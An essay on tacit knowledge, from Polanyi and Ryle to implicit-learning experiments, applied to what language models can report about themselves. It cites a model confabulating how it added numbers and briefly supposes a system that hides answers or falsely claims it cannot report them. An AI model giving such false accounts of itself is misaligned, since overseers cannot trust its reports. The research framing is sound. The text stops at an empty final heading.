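# Tacit and distributed knowledge that competent systems cannot readily report

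## What does it mean to know more than one can say?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shapes what a person or machine does but that its holder cannot readily put into words. The standard example is recognising a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, but they cannot say which features they go by, and any description they gave would fit many strangers. The example comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. His 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell".

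Some examples now come from machines. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model roughly estimated the sum while separately calculating the exact last digit, then combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

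### Polanyi's thesis

Polanyi's earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with skills. A cyclist can keep upright without being able to say how, even while holding "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea of it." But it would be odd to say that someone knows how to ride and does not know how to coordinate the muscle movements that riding consists of. Polanyi therefore argued that the cyclist must know those movements too, but cannot tell what they are.

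Polanyi explained tacit knowledge by saying that people attend to a whole while relying on its parts. A blind man exploring with a stick feels the kerb at the far end by relying on the jolts of the handle against his palm. Polanyi called the attending "focal" and the relying "subsidiary", and held that people can tell what they know focally but are unsure or ignorant of the rest. They can turn their attention to the parts, but then their performance suffers, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

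This thesis is more modest than it may sound. Polanyi accepted that motion studies, which break a skilled movement into its components, can identify some of the muscular acts involved, but the cyclist could ride before anyone did the study. He also did not equate the tacit with the unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body, yet cannot say what principles keep him upright. We therefore don't have to settle whether a neural network is conscious before asking whether it can report what it has learned.

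Polanyi also made a bolder claim, that explicit rules could never fully replace a skill because applying the rules also takes skill. He supported this more with examples than with proof. His modest claim, that people know more than they can say, does not depend on it.

### Some vocabulary

Philosophers distinguish know-how, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, from know-that, which is knowledge of a fact that a sentence can state, such as that Paris is the capital of France. (They disagree about whether know-how is itself a kind of know-that.) Tacit knowledge differs from know-how, because anyone can explain how to boil an egg, and a fact can be tacit for as long as its holder is unable to produce it. A report is a statement that a system makes about what it knows or how it reached an answer, such as naming the capital of France or explaining how it did a sum.

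The relevant machines here are neural networks, particularly language models. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns them into numbers and passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers that the network multiplies by in these layers, and they are set by training rather than written by a programmer. During training, a computer feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. After that, the weights stay fixed while the model runs. Activations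 are the numbers that the network computes as it processes a particular input, so they change with every input. Whatever the network has learned is in the weights, and the activations show how it is using that knowledge on a given input.

Neither set of numbers is easy to read, because networks spread each item over many weights or units and use each weight or unit for many items. This is called distributed representation. Lindsey and colleagues note that a single neuron, one of the units inside a layer, typically does several seemingly unrelated jobs. Researchers suspect this happens partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. So an engineer cannot look up the Eiffel Tower's location in the file of weights.

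Researchers can look for information that a network does not report by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the information from the network's activations. They run the network on many inputs for which they already know the answer, record the activations, and train the probe to predict the answer from them. If the probe also succeeds on new inputs, the activations contained the information, whether or not the network ever states it, but this does not prove that the network uses it.

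Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, considers whether any of this counts as knowledge using an account by the philosopher Martin Davies, who placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge because it finds "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and answers from it. A network that sorts cats from dogs may merely conform to a rule. Its correct answers are consistent with going by the shape of the ears, but also with going by the shape of the pupils.

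For the middle case, Davies requires that related answers have a common cause. If one mechanism in the network handles every sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower, altering that mechanism should change all the answers together. If the network had memorised each sentence separately, altering one item would change only one answer. Davies thought that networks with distributed representation would fail this requirement, because the same word produces a somewhat different pattern of activation in each context, leaving no common pattern to trigger a common mechanism. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough, and that language models group inputs with similar meanings closely together.

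Some philosophers object to calling tacit knowledge "knowledge", because knowing something normally involves believing it and having the concepts to think it, and a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without either. Budding sets this objection aside and keeps the term for its use in explaining behaviour, which seems fair as long as nobody reads more into it. "Tacit" can also mislead, because Budding applies it to rules that an observer cannot simply read off the system, whereas Polanyi applies it to what the knower cannot tell. An engineer might well locate a rule inside a network that has no way of describing it.

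### Four reasons a report can fail

A system may be unable to report something for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

A person with a name on the tip of the tongue has stored the name but cannot retrieve it. Language models sometimes have a similar problem, called a recall failure, in which the model has stored a fact but cannot produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for recall failures in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the crucial name and had it supply the name, either by finishing the sentence or by answering a question placed at that point. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in different phrasings and in both directions. In their example, a model can answer where the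 band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two leading models of 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", which means producing intermediate text before the answer. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since success on either passage task counted as storage while recall required passing all four questions. But letting models think first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, which is hard to explain if the facts were absent.

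A hint can also help a model produce an answer it otherwise gets wrong. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, while a random token lowered accuracy. The right token gives away part of the answer, so a model may not have stored every answer it completed correctly. However, the models could reach most of the corrected answers by reasoning without the hint.

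Probing a model's activations reveals the same failure. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small models about 1,700 questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and trained a probe to judge from the activations whether a proposed answer was correct. They measured knowledge by how often a correct answer ranked above a wrong one. By that measure, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best score they could compute from the models' output probabilities, ranging from 14% more for one model to 57% more for another. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 tries. In these cases the researchers had to add the correct answer to the list themselves, so the result is closer to recognition than recall.

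In other cases, the system uses information in a procedure but stores no statement of it that it could retrieve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer say of a rival chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for beating the program, but nothing inside the program was equivalent to that sentence. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) described two ways this could happen. The program might consider its pieces from least to most valuable, move on to the next piece whenever it finds no acceptable move, and score moves largely by how aggressive they are. Few opening moves are aggressive, so it soon reaches the queen. Alternatively, the program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit to draw the queen out. The habit would then depend partly on the opponents' play, much as the directions "two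 lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon" lead to a house without containing its address.

Cummins concludes that executing a rule differs from representing it. A rubber band stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching. Only a rule that a system represents can serve as a premise in its reasoning or be revised in light of evidence, so Cummins would not say that the chess program knows or believes anything about early queen moves. Davies's account allows more to count as knowledge. Whether or not we call the program's habit knowledge, hints would not help the program report it. The program would have to study its own games, as the rival programmer had done.

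A system might even have full access to its own workings and still be unable to describe them briefly. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the vision theorist Marr (1977) divides problems by whether they have a compact theory. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has one, and that theory holds whatever method is used to compute the transform. Other problems can be solved only by a large number of processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr suggested protein folding as a possible example. Only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment, but most of them matter at some moment, so a theory that leaves some out will go wrong.

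Recognising a face may be an example. Polanyi describes how the British police had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and the resulting picture could serve only as one clue among others. But this diagnosis is the hardest of the four to confirm. Marr warned that failing to find a simple theory does not show that none exists, and that a big, clumsy program can hide the decisions that would have revealed it. What counts as a short description also depends on the vocabulary. Budding points out that a structure that can't be described in everyday words may have a description in technical ones.

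The remaining failure, confabulation, does not look like a failure. It is a sincere but false account, given without awareness that it is made up. Polanyi's cyclist with the wrong theory of balance is a mild case. Polanyi also cites an experiment in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. Claude's story about carrying the one also counts, if "sincere" means only that the model was not passing over a true account it could have given. Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training, because a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add separately.

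Confabulation can accompany any of the other failures. A system that cannot give the true account may give a plausible story instead, which can keep the listener from noticing that something is missing, as they would if the system gave no answer.

### Inability and dishonesty

Lying is a fifth case, and it differs from the others because a liar could give the true account but gives another. Better incentives may therefore get the truth from a liar, but not from someone who has no true account to give. Lies and confabulations can be hard to tell apart because the wording can be identical.

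Examining a model's internals also doesn't settle whether it is concealing an answer or failing to recall it. Gekhman and colleagues found signs of the right answer in a model that kept giving wrong ones, which is what one would expect from concealment. But their questions were about facts such as who wrote a book or who married whom, which a model has no evident reason to conceal, and a recall failure explains the result well enough. Stronger evidence of a lie would be that the system readily gives the true answer in other settings but withholds it when the truth would be to its disadvantage. The opposite mistake is also possible. A system might claim that it cannot report something when it can, and an observer who expects tacit knowledge might believe it.

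The difference between knowing something and being able to say it matters a good deal for AI safety. A capable system needs an accurate model of the world anyway, so honest reporting might require only a small addition that connects this model to what the system says. Tacit knowledge is a reason to doubt that the addition is small, and researchers have begun to measure it.

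## Is know-how a kind of factual knowledge?

If knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing certain facts, a cyclist who can't explain how to balance may just be unable to put those facts into words. Otherwise, there may be no facts to state. Philosophers have argued about this since November 1945, when Gilbert Ryle of Oxford lectured against what he called the "intellectualist legend". He developed the argument in his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*.

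### Ryle's regress

*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946) argues against the view that an action is intelligent only because the agent considers some suitable truth or rule and steers the action by it. Ryle objected that people can consider rules intelligently or stupidly. A chess player might recall the wrong maxim, or recall the right one and not see how it applies. If all intelligence came from an earlier act of considering, that act would have to be intelligent too, so it would need a still earlier one, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle compared this to a world in which nobody can borrow money because nobody has any.

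Philosophers disagree about how exactly the argument runs. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* has three premises:

- Anyone who performs an action uses their knowledge of how to perform it.
- Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some proposition, meaning something that can be true or false.
- To use one's knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate that proposition.

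Suppose that every action uses know-how, that know-how consists in knowing a proposition, and that using this knowledge requires contemplating the proposition. A woman who swims a length must then contemplate a proposition about swimming. Contemplating is also an action, so she must contemplate another proposition about how to contemplate, and so on without end. Since people do swim, at least one of these premises is false, and Ryle rejected the claim that know-how consists in knowing a proposition.

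In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) makes the same point with assembly instructions. To follow them, a person must already know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If knowing these things required further instructions, following those would require still more, and so on.

Ryle also argued that facts are not enough for skill. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all, recites them perfectly and still plays badly. In another example, borrowed from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a further premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too and still doesn't see it. Adding more premises won't help, because the pupil lacks the ability to move from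 premises to a conclusion.

Having the maxims somewhere in his mind would not explain why a skilled player plays well, because a fool might have them too. Ryle called it a "shuffle" to say that the player knows them "implicitly".

In Ryle's view, people exercise know-how in the performance itself, and someone works out the rules afterwards. People were good at fishing and cooking before Izaak Walton and Mrs Beeton wrote their manuals. Ryle said that experts in a discipline "cannot tell us what they know", but also that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He saw explaining as a separate skill, which a good performer may lack. Telling others how to behave, for instance, takes the abilities to abstract, to express and to impress, as well as knowing how to behave.

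### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Ryle's view was orthodox until 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended intellectualism in their paper *Knowing How*. They argued that only intentional actions draw on know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. People often contemplate a proposition unintentionally, as when a driver sees a red light and brakes, so contemplating need not require further know-how and the regress stops. Carl Ginet had argued in 1975 that people can also use knowledge without contemplating it at all. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without thinking about how doors open.

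Ryle's defenders have tried to revive his regress argument without relying on contemplation. A driver who checks the blind spot before reversing may do so intelligently without intending to, and using the right piece of knowledge at the right moment seems to require know-how. But if every use of a fact requires further know-how, then every use of know-how would seem to require more know-how too, and Ryle would face the same regress. Both sides can escape it only if some knowledge can be used without other knowledge directing its use.

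The two sides may also not be discussing the same thing. Ryle attacked the idea that intelligent action requires inner acts of considering truths. Modern intellectualists talk instead about mental states of grasping a proposition, which need not involve any such act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, a debate that takes such states for granted begs the question against Ryle.

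Stanley and Williamson's positive argument is about language. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows a fact that answers the question "Where could I find one?" Knowing who, knowing when and knowing what to do work the same way. So if Mary knows how to make pasta, she should know a fact that answers "How could I make pasta?", and one recipe is enough. *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu, 2025) takes this formula from their paper: a person *x* knows how to do *F* if, for some relevant way *w*, *x* knows that *w* is a way for *x* to do *F*.

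This account seems to make know-how too easy to get. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true. She now knows, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim, but she still cannot swim.

Stanley and Williamson answered that she must also grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something, and the same fact can have several. A man might see in a mirror that someone's trousers are on fire without realising he is looking at himself. He knows about the fire, but he will not reach for water until he thinks of the trousers as his own. Similarly, the beginner thinks of the stroke as "what that swimmer is doing", whereas someone who can swim thinks of it in a way that guides her own limbs.

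Rusu notes that critics of practical modes of presentation include the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, who challenged the idea in 2002. Critics usually complain that these modes are obscure or that they presuppose the know-how they are supposed to explain. Stanley later tried to do without them. He suggested that a beginner knows only how she could swim after training, whereas a swimmer knows how she could swim in her present physical state. One objection is the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who forgets how she swims. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and correctly tells her that this is how she can swim in her present state. She now knows the fact that Stanley requires, but she would still drown if she tried to swim.

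Carlotta Pavese has made the idea more precise by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can execute and specifies how to combine them. To represent a task practically, on her account, is to represent it through instructions one can carry out. This is much less obscure, but it moves intellectualism closer to Ryle's view, because the representation counts as practical only if the system can already perform the basic operations.

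Another objection to intellectualism is that some languages have a separate way of ascribing skills. Russian has a verb for being able to do something through skill, and speakers can use it to say, without contradiction, that John knows how to play the piano but lacks the skill to do so. Intellectualists reply that the first half of that sentence means only that John knows how a person could play.

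Another objection starts from the view, held by most philosophers, that a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. In an example by Yuri Cath, Charlie learns to change a light bulb from the one accurate entry in a manual whose disgruntled author filled the rest with errors. His belief about how to do it is true by luck, yet he seems to know how to change a bulb. But intuitions about such cases vary, and experimental results are mixed.

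A further argument comes from a patient known as HM, who could not form new memories of facts or events after brain surgery for epilepsy. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror, which suggests that he improved without learning any facts. However, someone had to remind him what the task was at the start of each trial, so his performance still depended partly on facts. Stanley himself concedes, according to a review of his book *Know How* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that his analysis might not fit the findings of cognitive science. Those findings might even show that knowing how is "the phlogiston of folk psychology", a reference to a substance that chemists once wrongly believed burning things gave off.

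### A fact can still be unsayable

Some critics of intellectualism argue that if know-how were knowledge of facts, people could state the facts, and often they can't. Stanley replies that in a sense they always can. A punch-drunk boxer can act out his technique and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw", which states a fact just as "This is the tool for the job" does. But the boxer may show only part of his technique on any one occasion, and then "this" doesn't refer to all of it. Also, a listener who can't see him learns nothing about the technique from the sentence, and one who can see him still has to interpret the performance.

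Intellectualists can instead deny that people must be able to state every fact they know. On this view, a swimmer may grasp a fact about swimming through practical concepts that have no equivalent in words. This reply is reasonable, but it means the swimmer may have nothing informative to say even if Stanley and Williamson are right about know-how.

Some skilled people even deny what they are doing. When players catch a ball, their eyes jump ahead of it at least once during its flight. These jumps are part of how they catch, but the players believe they watch the ball the whole time. Intellectualists can explain how such players could know the relevant fact by adopting an undemanding notion of belief, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would succeed if it were true. The players then believe that their actual method is a way to catch a ball, even though they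 would describe that method wrongly. But in this sense of "belief", a person's knowing a fact no longer gives us much reason to expect them to report it accurately.

Ryle's position also leaves open whether people can report their know-how. An angler who writes a manual has know-how, and so does one who can only demonstrate. To predict whether someone can report what they know, we need to ask how they hold that knowledge and what it is connected to.

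### Three accounts of unspoken knowledge

In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the idea of implicit knowledge, which Ryle had dismissed. He pointed out that people who cannot explain how they do something may still have the information. He pictured a little man in a person's head who keeps a library. When the person decides to tie his shoes, the little man takes down the volume on shoe-tying and follows the instructions. Ryle would ask how the little man knows how to follow them. Fodor answered that the instructions break down into elementary ones, which the nervous system carries out without anybody reading them. Similarly, a computer processor adds two numbers because of how its circuits are wired, without looking up a rule for addition.

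Fodor also proposed a test. If a person can do something but can't explain how, and the best simulation of their behaviour goes through a certain series of steps, then the person tacitly knows that those steps are how to do it. But different series of steps can produce the same behaviour. Budding cites a similar objection that the philosopher W. V. Quine made in 1970 to Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar. If several sets of rules fit everything a speaker says, what makes one of them the set the speaker is using?

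In 1978 Stephen Stich asked how such states differ from ordinary beliefs. He called them subdoxastic, meaning "below belief", and identified two differences. People can usually become aware of their beliefs and state them, but they cannot do this with subdoxastic states. Beliefs also combine freely in reasoning, while subdoxastic states are largely cut off from the rest of a person's thinking. Suppose a speaker's mind contains a rule of grammar, and the speaker believes that if this rule is correct, Chomsky is badly mistaken. The speaker will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the speaker can use the rule to produce and understand sentences but not to reason about linguists.

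This suggests a way to study unspoken knowledge without asking for a report: testing whether the system can use the information for a new purpose. A system can also report a fact accurately without being able to use it. Ryle described a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but, when told how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley, can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. He called this "museum-possession" of a fact, as opposed to "workshop-possession". The language model that can say where Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band first played at that club, has a similar limitation.

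Martin Davies's requirement of a common cause, published in 1990, offers an answer to Quine, because an experimenter can tell two sets of rules apart by interfering with a mechanism and seeing which answers change together. Budding sets out the full account as three conditions:

- The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings.
- One mechanism must produce all the responses that share a pattern.
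- The inputs that belong to the pattern must share some physical property that brings this mechanism into play.

### Do language models meet Davies's requirement?

Davies thought that networks with distributed representation fail the last condition. A conventional program stores "coffee" as the same string of symbols in every phrase, but a network's pattern of activation for the word varies with the context. This puts a network that handles thousands of new sentences in the same category as a table that lists every answer separately. That seems too harsh, which is a good reason to re-examine the condition.

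Budding requires only that inputs with similar meanings lie close together, but still needs evidence that a common mechanism handles them. Budding finds this evidence in an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, to change single facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged.

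Closeness alone proves little. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" are presumably close too, because they are about the same thing. A network could also process neighbouring inputs by separate routes.

In models such as GPT-J, the network's first layer, the embedding layer, gives each token the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Later layers add the context, although Budding also says that the embedding layer takes account of it. A repeated word therefore does provide an identical input, which is what Davies originally asked for. Paraphrases with no important words in common, such as "Mark Twain" and "the author of *Huckleberry Finn*", are harder cases. The later layers have to bring these inputs together, and researchers would need to check whether they do.

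The editing experiment is better evidence, but it has a weakness that Budding acknowledges. When Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work, they found that edits in other places were about as effective as edits where the fact seemed to be stored. An edit might therefore add a new answer that overrides the old one, wherever the old one came from. If so, the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower could all change together even if they didn't originally come from the same mechanism. A more convincing test would be to disable the suspected mechanism and see whether the model loses all these answers and little else.

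Budding calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right. The argument does show that distributed representation is no reason to deny that language models can have tacit knowledge. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a given model has tacit knowledge of a given fact in Davies's sense. Facts may be spread over several layers, which would make the common mechanism harder to find.

Even a clear success would not show what a model can report. GPT-J can readily report where the Eiffel Tower is, so this knowledge is tacit only in the sense that an engineer can't read it off the weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding numbers could also meet Davies's requirement, if one mechanism handles many different sums, yet the model reports a different method. The requirement does offer a way to check such reports, because a system's claim to follow a rule is accurate only if the behaviour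 that the rule describes has a common cause.

### What could the chess program truthfully report?

Dennett described a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" although it contains no such thought. An opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but the habit emerged from processes that were about other things. Dennett suspected that many human beliefs are related to what happens in the brain in a similarly indirect way.

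Fodor replied in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics* that a thinking system must represent the things it thinks about, such as the positions of chess pieces, but need not represent the rules by which it thinks. As Ryle's pupil illustrates, a system that stored every rule of inference as one more premise would never reach a conclusion. Any system that reasons from stored statements must therefore follow some rules that it has not stored, and it won't find those rules by searching its memory.

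Davies's test gives different results depending on why the program brings its queen out early. In one of Cummins's versions, it does so because few opening moves by its lesser pieces meet its standard for aggression. If a programmer made it favour aggression less, the early queen moves should become rarer together, which suggests a common cause. But the program would also move its other pieces more cautiously, so the cause is a general preference for aggressive moves rather than a specific rule about the queen. In Cummins's other version, good opponents draw the queen out, so the habit could disappear against weaker opponents without any change to the program.

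Suppose the program could read its own code and answer questions in English, and someone asked whether it tries to get its queen out early. If it said no, that would be true, since it has no such aim, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how it plays. If it said yes, the listener could predict its moves but would be wrong about the reason for them. The listener might also expect the program to stop if someone convinced it that early queen moves are bad, but it has no belief about them to revise. It could print its entire code, but the listener would still have to find the habit in it.

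A more helpful answer would be that the program usually brings its queen out early, though it has no rule requiring this, because it tries its lesser pieces first and rates few of their opening moves as aggressive enough. The answer should also include the kinds of opponent this holds against. To give that answer, the program would have to study its past games, then replay some openings with different settings to find the cause. Anyone with a copy of the program could do the same, so it would have no privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Until it had run those tests, its honest answer would be that it didn't know.

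## What do people learn without being able to state it?

A cyclist's knowledge is hard to study because nobody kept track of what the cyclist learned. Psychologists get around this by teaching people something artificial, so that they know exactly what there was to learn and can compare how well people perform with what they can say. In 1967 the American psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" for learning without awareness of what one is learning. He also devised the experiment that much of the later work builds on.

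### Letter strings

Reber's participants studied strings from an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may follow which. The table shows a small one. You make a string by beginning at the start, writing down one of the permitted letters, going where it leads, and repeating until you reach the end.

| Position | Permitted letters |
|---|---|
| Start | T (go to 1) or V (go to 3) |
| 1 | P (stay at 1) or T (go to 2) |
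| 2 | X (go to 3) or S (end) |
| 3 | X (stay at 3) or V (go to 4) |
| 4 | P (go to 2) or S (end) |

TPPPTXVS is a legal string. The first T leads to position 1, the three Ps stay there, and T, X, V and S lead through the remaining positions to the end. PPPTXTVS has the same letters but is illegal, because no string can begin with P.

Reber had people memorise strings from a grammar like this without telling them there were any rules. They then sorted new strings by whether they followed the rules. They got 79% of 44 strings right, when guessing would have got about half, yet they could not report the rules. These figures come from *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994), a critical review of the evidence for implicit learning.

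Participants in such experiments can give reasons for some of their judgments. In a 1978 study by Reber and Rhianon Allen, they gave reasons for 821 out of 2,000 judgments. They most often mentioned a permitted or forbidden pair of letters, especially the pair at the start of a string.

In 1989 Robert Mathews and colleagues tested how useful such remarks are. They interrupted people during training and had them tell an imaginary partner how to pick out the grammatical strings. Other people then tried the task using these instructions and did worse than those who had trained, which suggests that the trained people knew more than they had said.

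Some people may not have known that they had learned anything. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* cites an experiment in which people classified 65% of strings correctly when they said they were literally guessing. But this figure comes from only ten people, whose scores varied widely.

### Pressing keys and running a factory

Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced the serial reaction time task in 1987. A mark appears at one of four positions on a screen, and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. The positions follow a repeating sequence, but the participant isn't told this. In a version that Daniel Willingham and colleagues published in 1989, the sequence was DBCACBDCBA, with each letter standing for a position.

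Nissen and Bullemer's participants got faster with practice, then slowed down again when random positions replaced the sequence. They must therefore have learned something about the sequence, and not just gotten used to the keys. As Frensch and Miner (1994) recount, tests that asked participants to recall the sequence or predict the next position showed that they had not necessarily been aware of it.

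Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people controlling simulated systems. One was a sugar factory. On each turn the participant chose how many workers to employ, trying to keep sugar output at a target. The computer calculated the output as follows:

output = 2 × workers − previous output + *r*

Workers are counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, and *r* is randomly −1, 0 or 1. Because the next output depends partly on the previous one, the same decision can have different effects. If output was 7,000 tons and the manager employs 800 workers, the next output will be about 9,000 tons. If the manager then changes nothing, output will fall back to about 7,000 tons.

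Practice made people better at controlling these systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Telling people how a system worked improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk aloud as they made their decisions. Ryle's chess pupil similarly could recite every maxim but still played badly.

A small change to a rule can make it much harder to state. In 1988 Neil Hayes and Broadbent had people try to make a simulated person friendly. Participants chose attitudes from a 12-point scale, from very unfriendly to loving, and the simulated person replied with an attitude two points below one of their choices, give or take one point. People could describe the relationship very accurately when the reply depended on the attitude they had just chosen. When it depended on their choice one turn earlier, they still learned the task but described the relationship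 very poorly.

Hayes and Broadbent thought the two versions drew on separate learning systems. As evidence, they reported that a distracting task affected the two versions in opposite ways. But Green and Shanks could not replicate this result in 1993.

### Learning without remembering

Researchers can also test patients with amnesia to investigate what knowledge people use in these tasks. These patients have poor memory for facts and events but can often acquire skills, as HM did with mirror drawing. Knowlton and Squire (1996) explain that if people classify strings by consciously remembering parts of the ones they studied, then patients who remember little should classify badly.

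People can learn patterns even when their memory for the examples is impaired. *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (Knowlton, Ramus and Squire, 1992) compared 13 patients with amnesia to 14 people without it. The patients classified new strings just as well, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. Nissen and Bullemer found that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking, could learn a repeating sequence of positions.

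In *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, Knowlton, Squire and Gluck had people predict which of two outcomes would follow from a combination of four cues. Each cue made one outcome more likely without guaranteeing it, so remembering a particular trial helped little. Patients with amnesia improved from 50% to about 65% correct, at the same rate as people without amnesia. People without amnesia pulled ahead only after about 50 trials, presumably because they could by then remember something useful about the task.

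This is good evidence that people can perform well without being able to recall what they learned from, but weaker evidence for a separate unconscious system. The patients recognised fewer strings than other people did, but they may still have remembered some. Judging whether a new string resembles the studied ones in general also takes a less exact memory than recognising a particular string. In computer simulations, a single memory that stores strings poorly can produce the same pattern of good classification and poor recognition.

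### Did the experimenters ask about the right thing?

Shanks and St. John argued in 1994 that none of these lines of research had established unconscious learning. They proposed two criteria an experiment should meet before anyone concludes that people are unaware of what they have learned.

Their Information Criterion requires the experimenter to ask about the information that actually improved performance. An experiment from the 1950s didn't do this. People said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. They began to produce more plurals but couldn't say what the experimenter was rewarding. In 1961 Don Dulany showed that they were following a different rule, to stay with the same kind of thing. Someone who got a murmur for "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", which is also a plural. They knew what they were doing, but the experimenter had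 asked about a rule they weren't using.

The Sensitivity Criterion requires a test of awareness that can detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does. An open question such as "What were the rules?" offers few reminders, while a participant classifying strings can look at each string. Memory researchers already knew that people recognise many items they fail to recall. A poor answer to an open question may therefore reflect a recall failure, as when a language model needs a hint to produce a fact.

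By these criteria, people trained on strings from an artificial grammar seem to learn mainly fragments of the strings. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, showed trained people pairs of letters and asked which ones they recognised. People found all but 3 of the 25 pairs from the training strings more familiar than the new pairs. This knowledge of pairs, together with knowledge of which pairs can begin and end a string, appeared sufficient to explain how well people classified strings. They were good at rejecting strings with forbidden pairs but very poor, though better than chance, at rejecting strings with permitted pairs in the wrong places.

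The illegal string PPPTXTVS comes from a similar experiment by Emile Servan-Schreiber and John Anderson. They divided the legal string into T, PPP, TX and VS, then rearranged these chunks. Participants accepted half of the strings rearranged this way, but only 26% of strings in which a chunk itself was wrong. They accepted only 70% of the legal strings they had already seen, so they were far from having learned the full grammar.

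If people learn only fragments of the letter strings they study, they can't state the rules because they never learned them. But they may also learn something more abstract. After studying letter strings, people can classify sequences of musical tones from the same grammar slightly better than chance, even though the strings contained no tones. Gerry Altmann and colleagues found an improvement of about five percentage points. Shanks and St. John accept that people must have learned something abstract in this case, but suggest it could be as simple as "the first two symbols are never the same", which people might be able to report.

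The criteria also cast doubt on the serial reaction time experiments. In the sequence DBCACBDCBA, B and C each appear three times and A and D only twice, so people can get faster just by expecting the more common positions. Shanks and colleagues gave one group a shuffled series with the same frequencies. This group sped up about as much as participants who had seen the real sequence but couldn't describe any of it. But when people who couldn't describe the sequence had to predict the next position, they got 5.7 of the first 10 right, compared with 2.7 for people with no training. They evidently had some usable knowledge that they hadn't reported in the interview.

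People might learn what to do in particular situations in the sugar factory without learning any formula, in which case questions about the formula would not test what they knew. Comparing how well people control the factory with how well they answer questions could also mislead. A good manager keeps output near the target and so sees fewer kinds of situation than a bad one, who may therefore be able to answer more questions about how the factory behaves. Good managers could then seem to have less access to what they know.

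### The dispute since 1994

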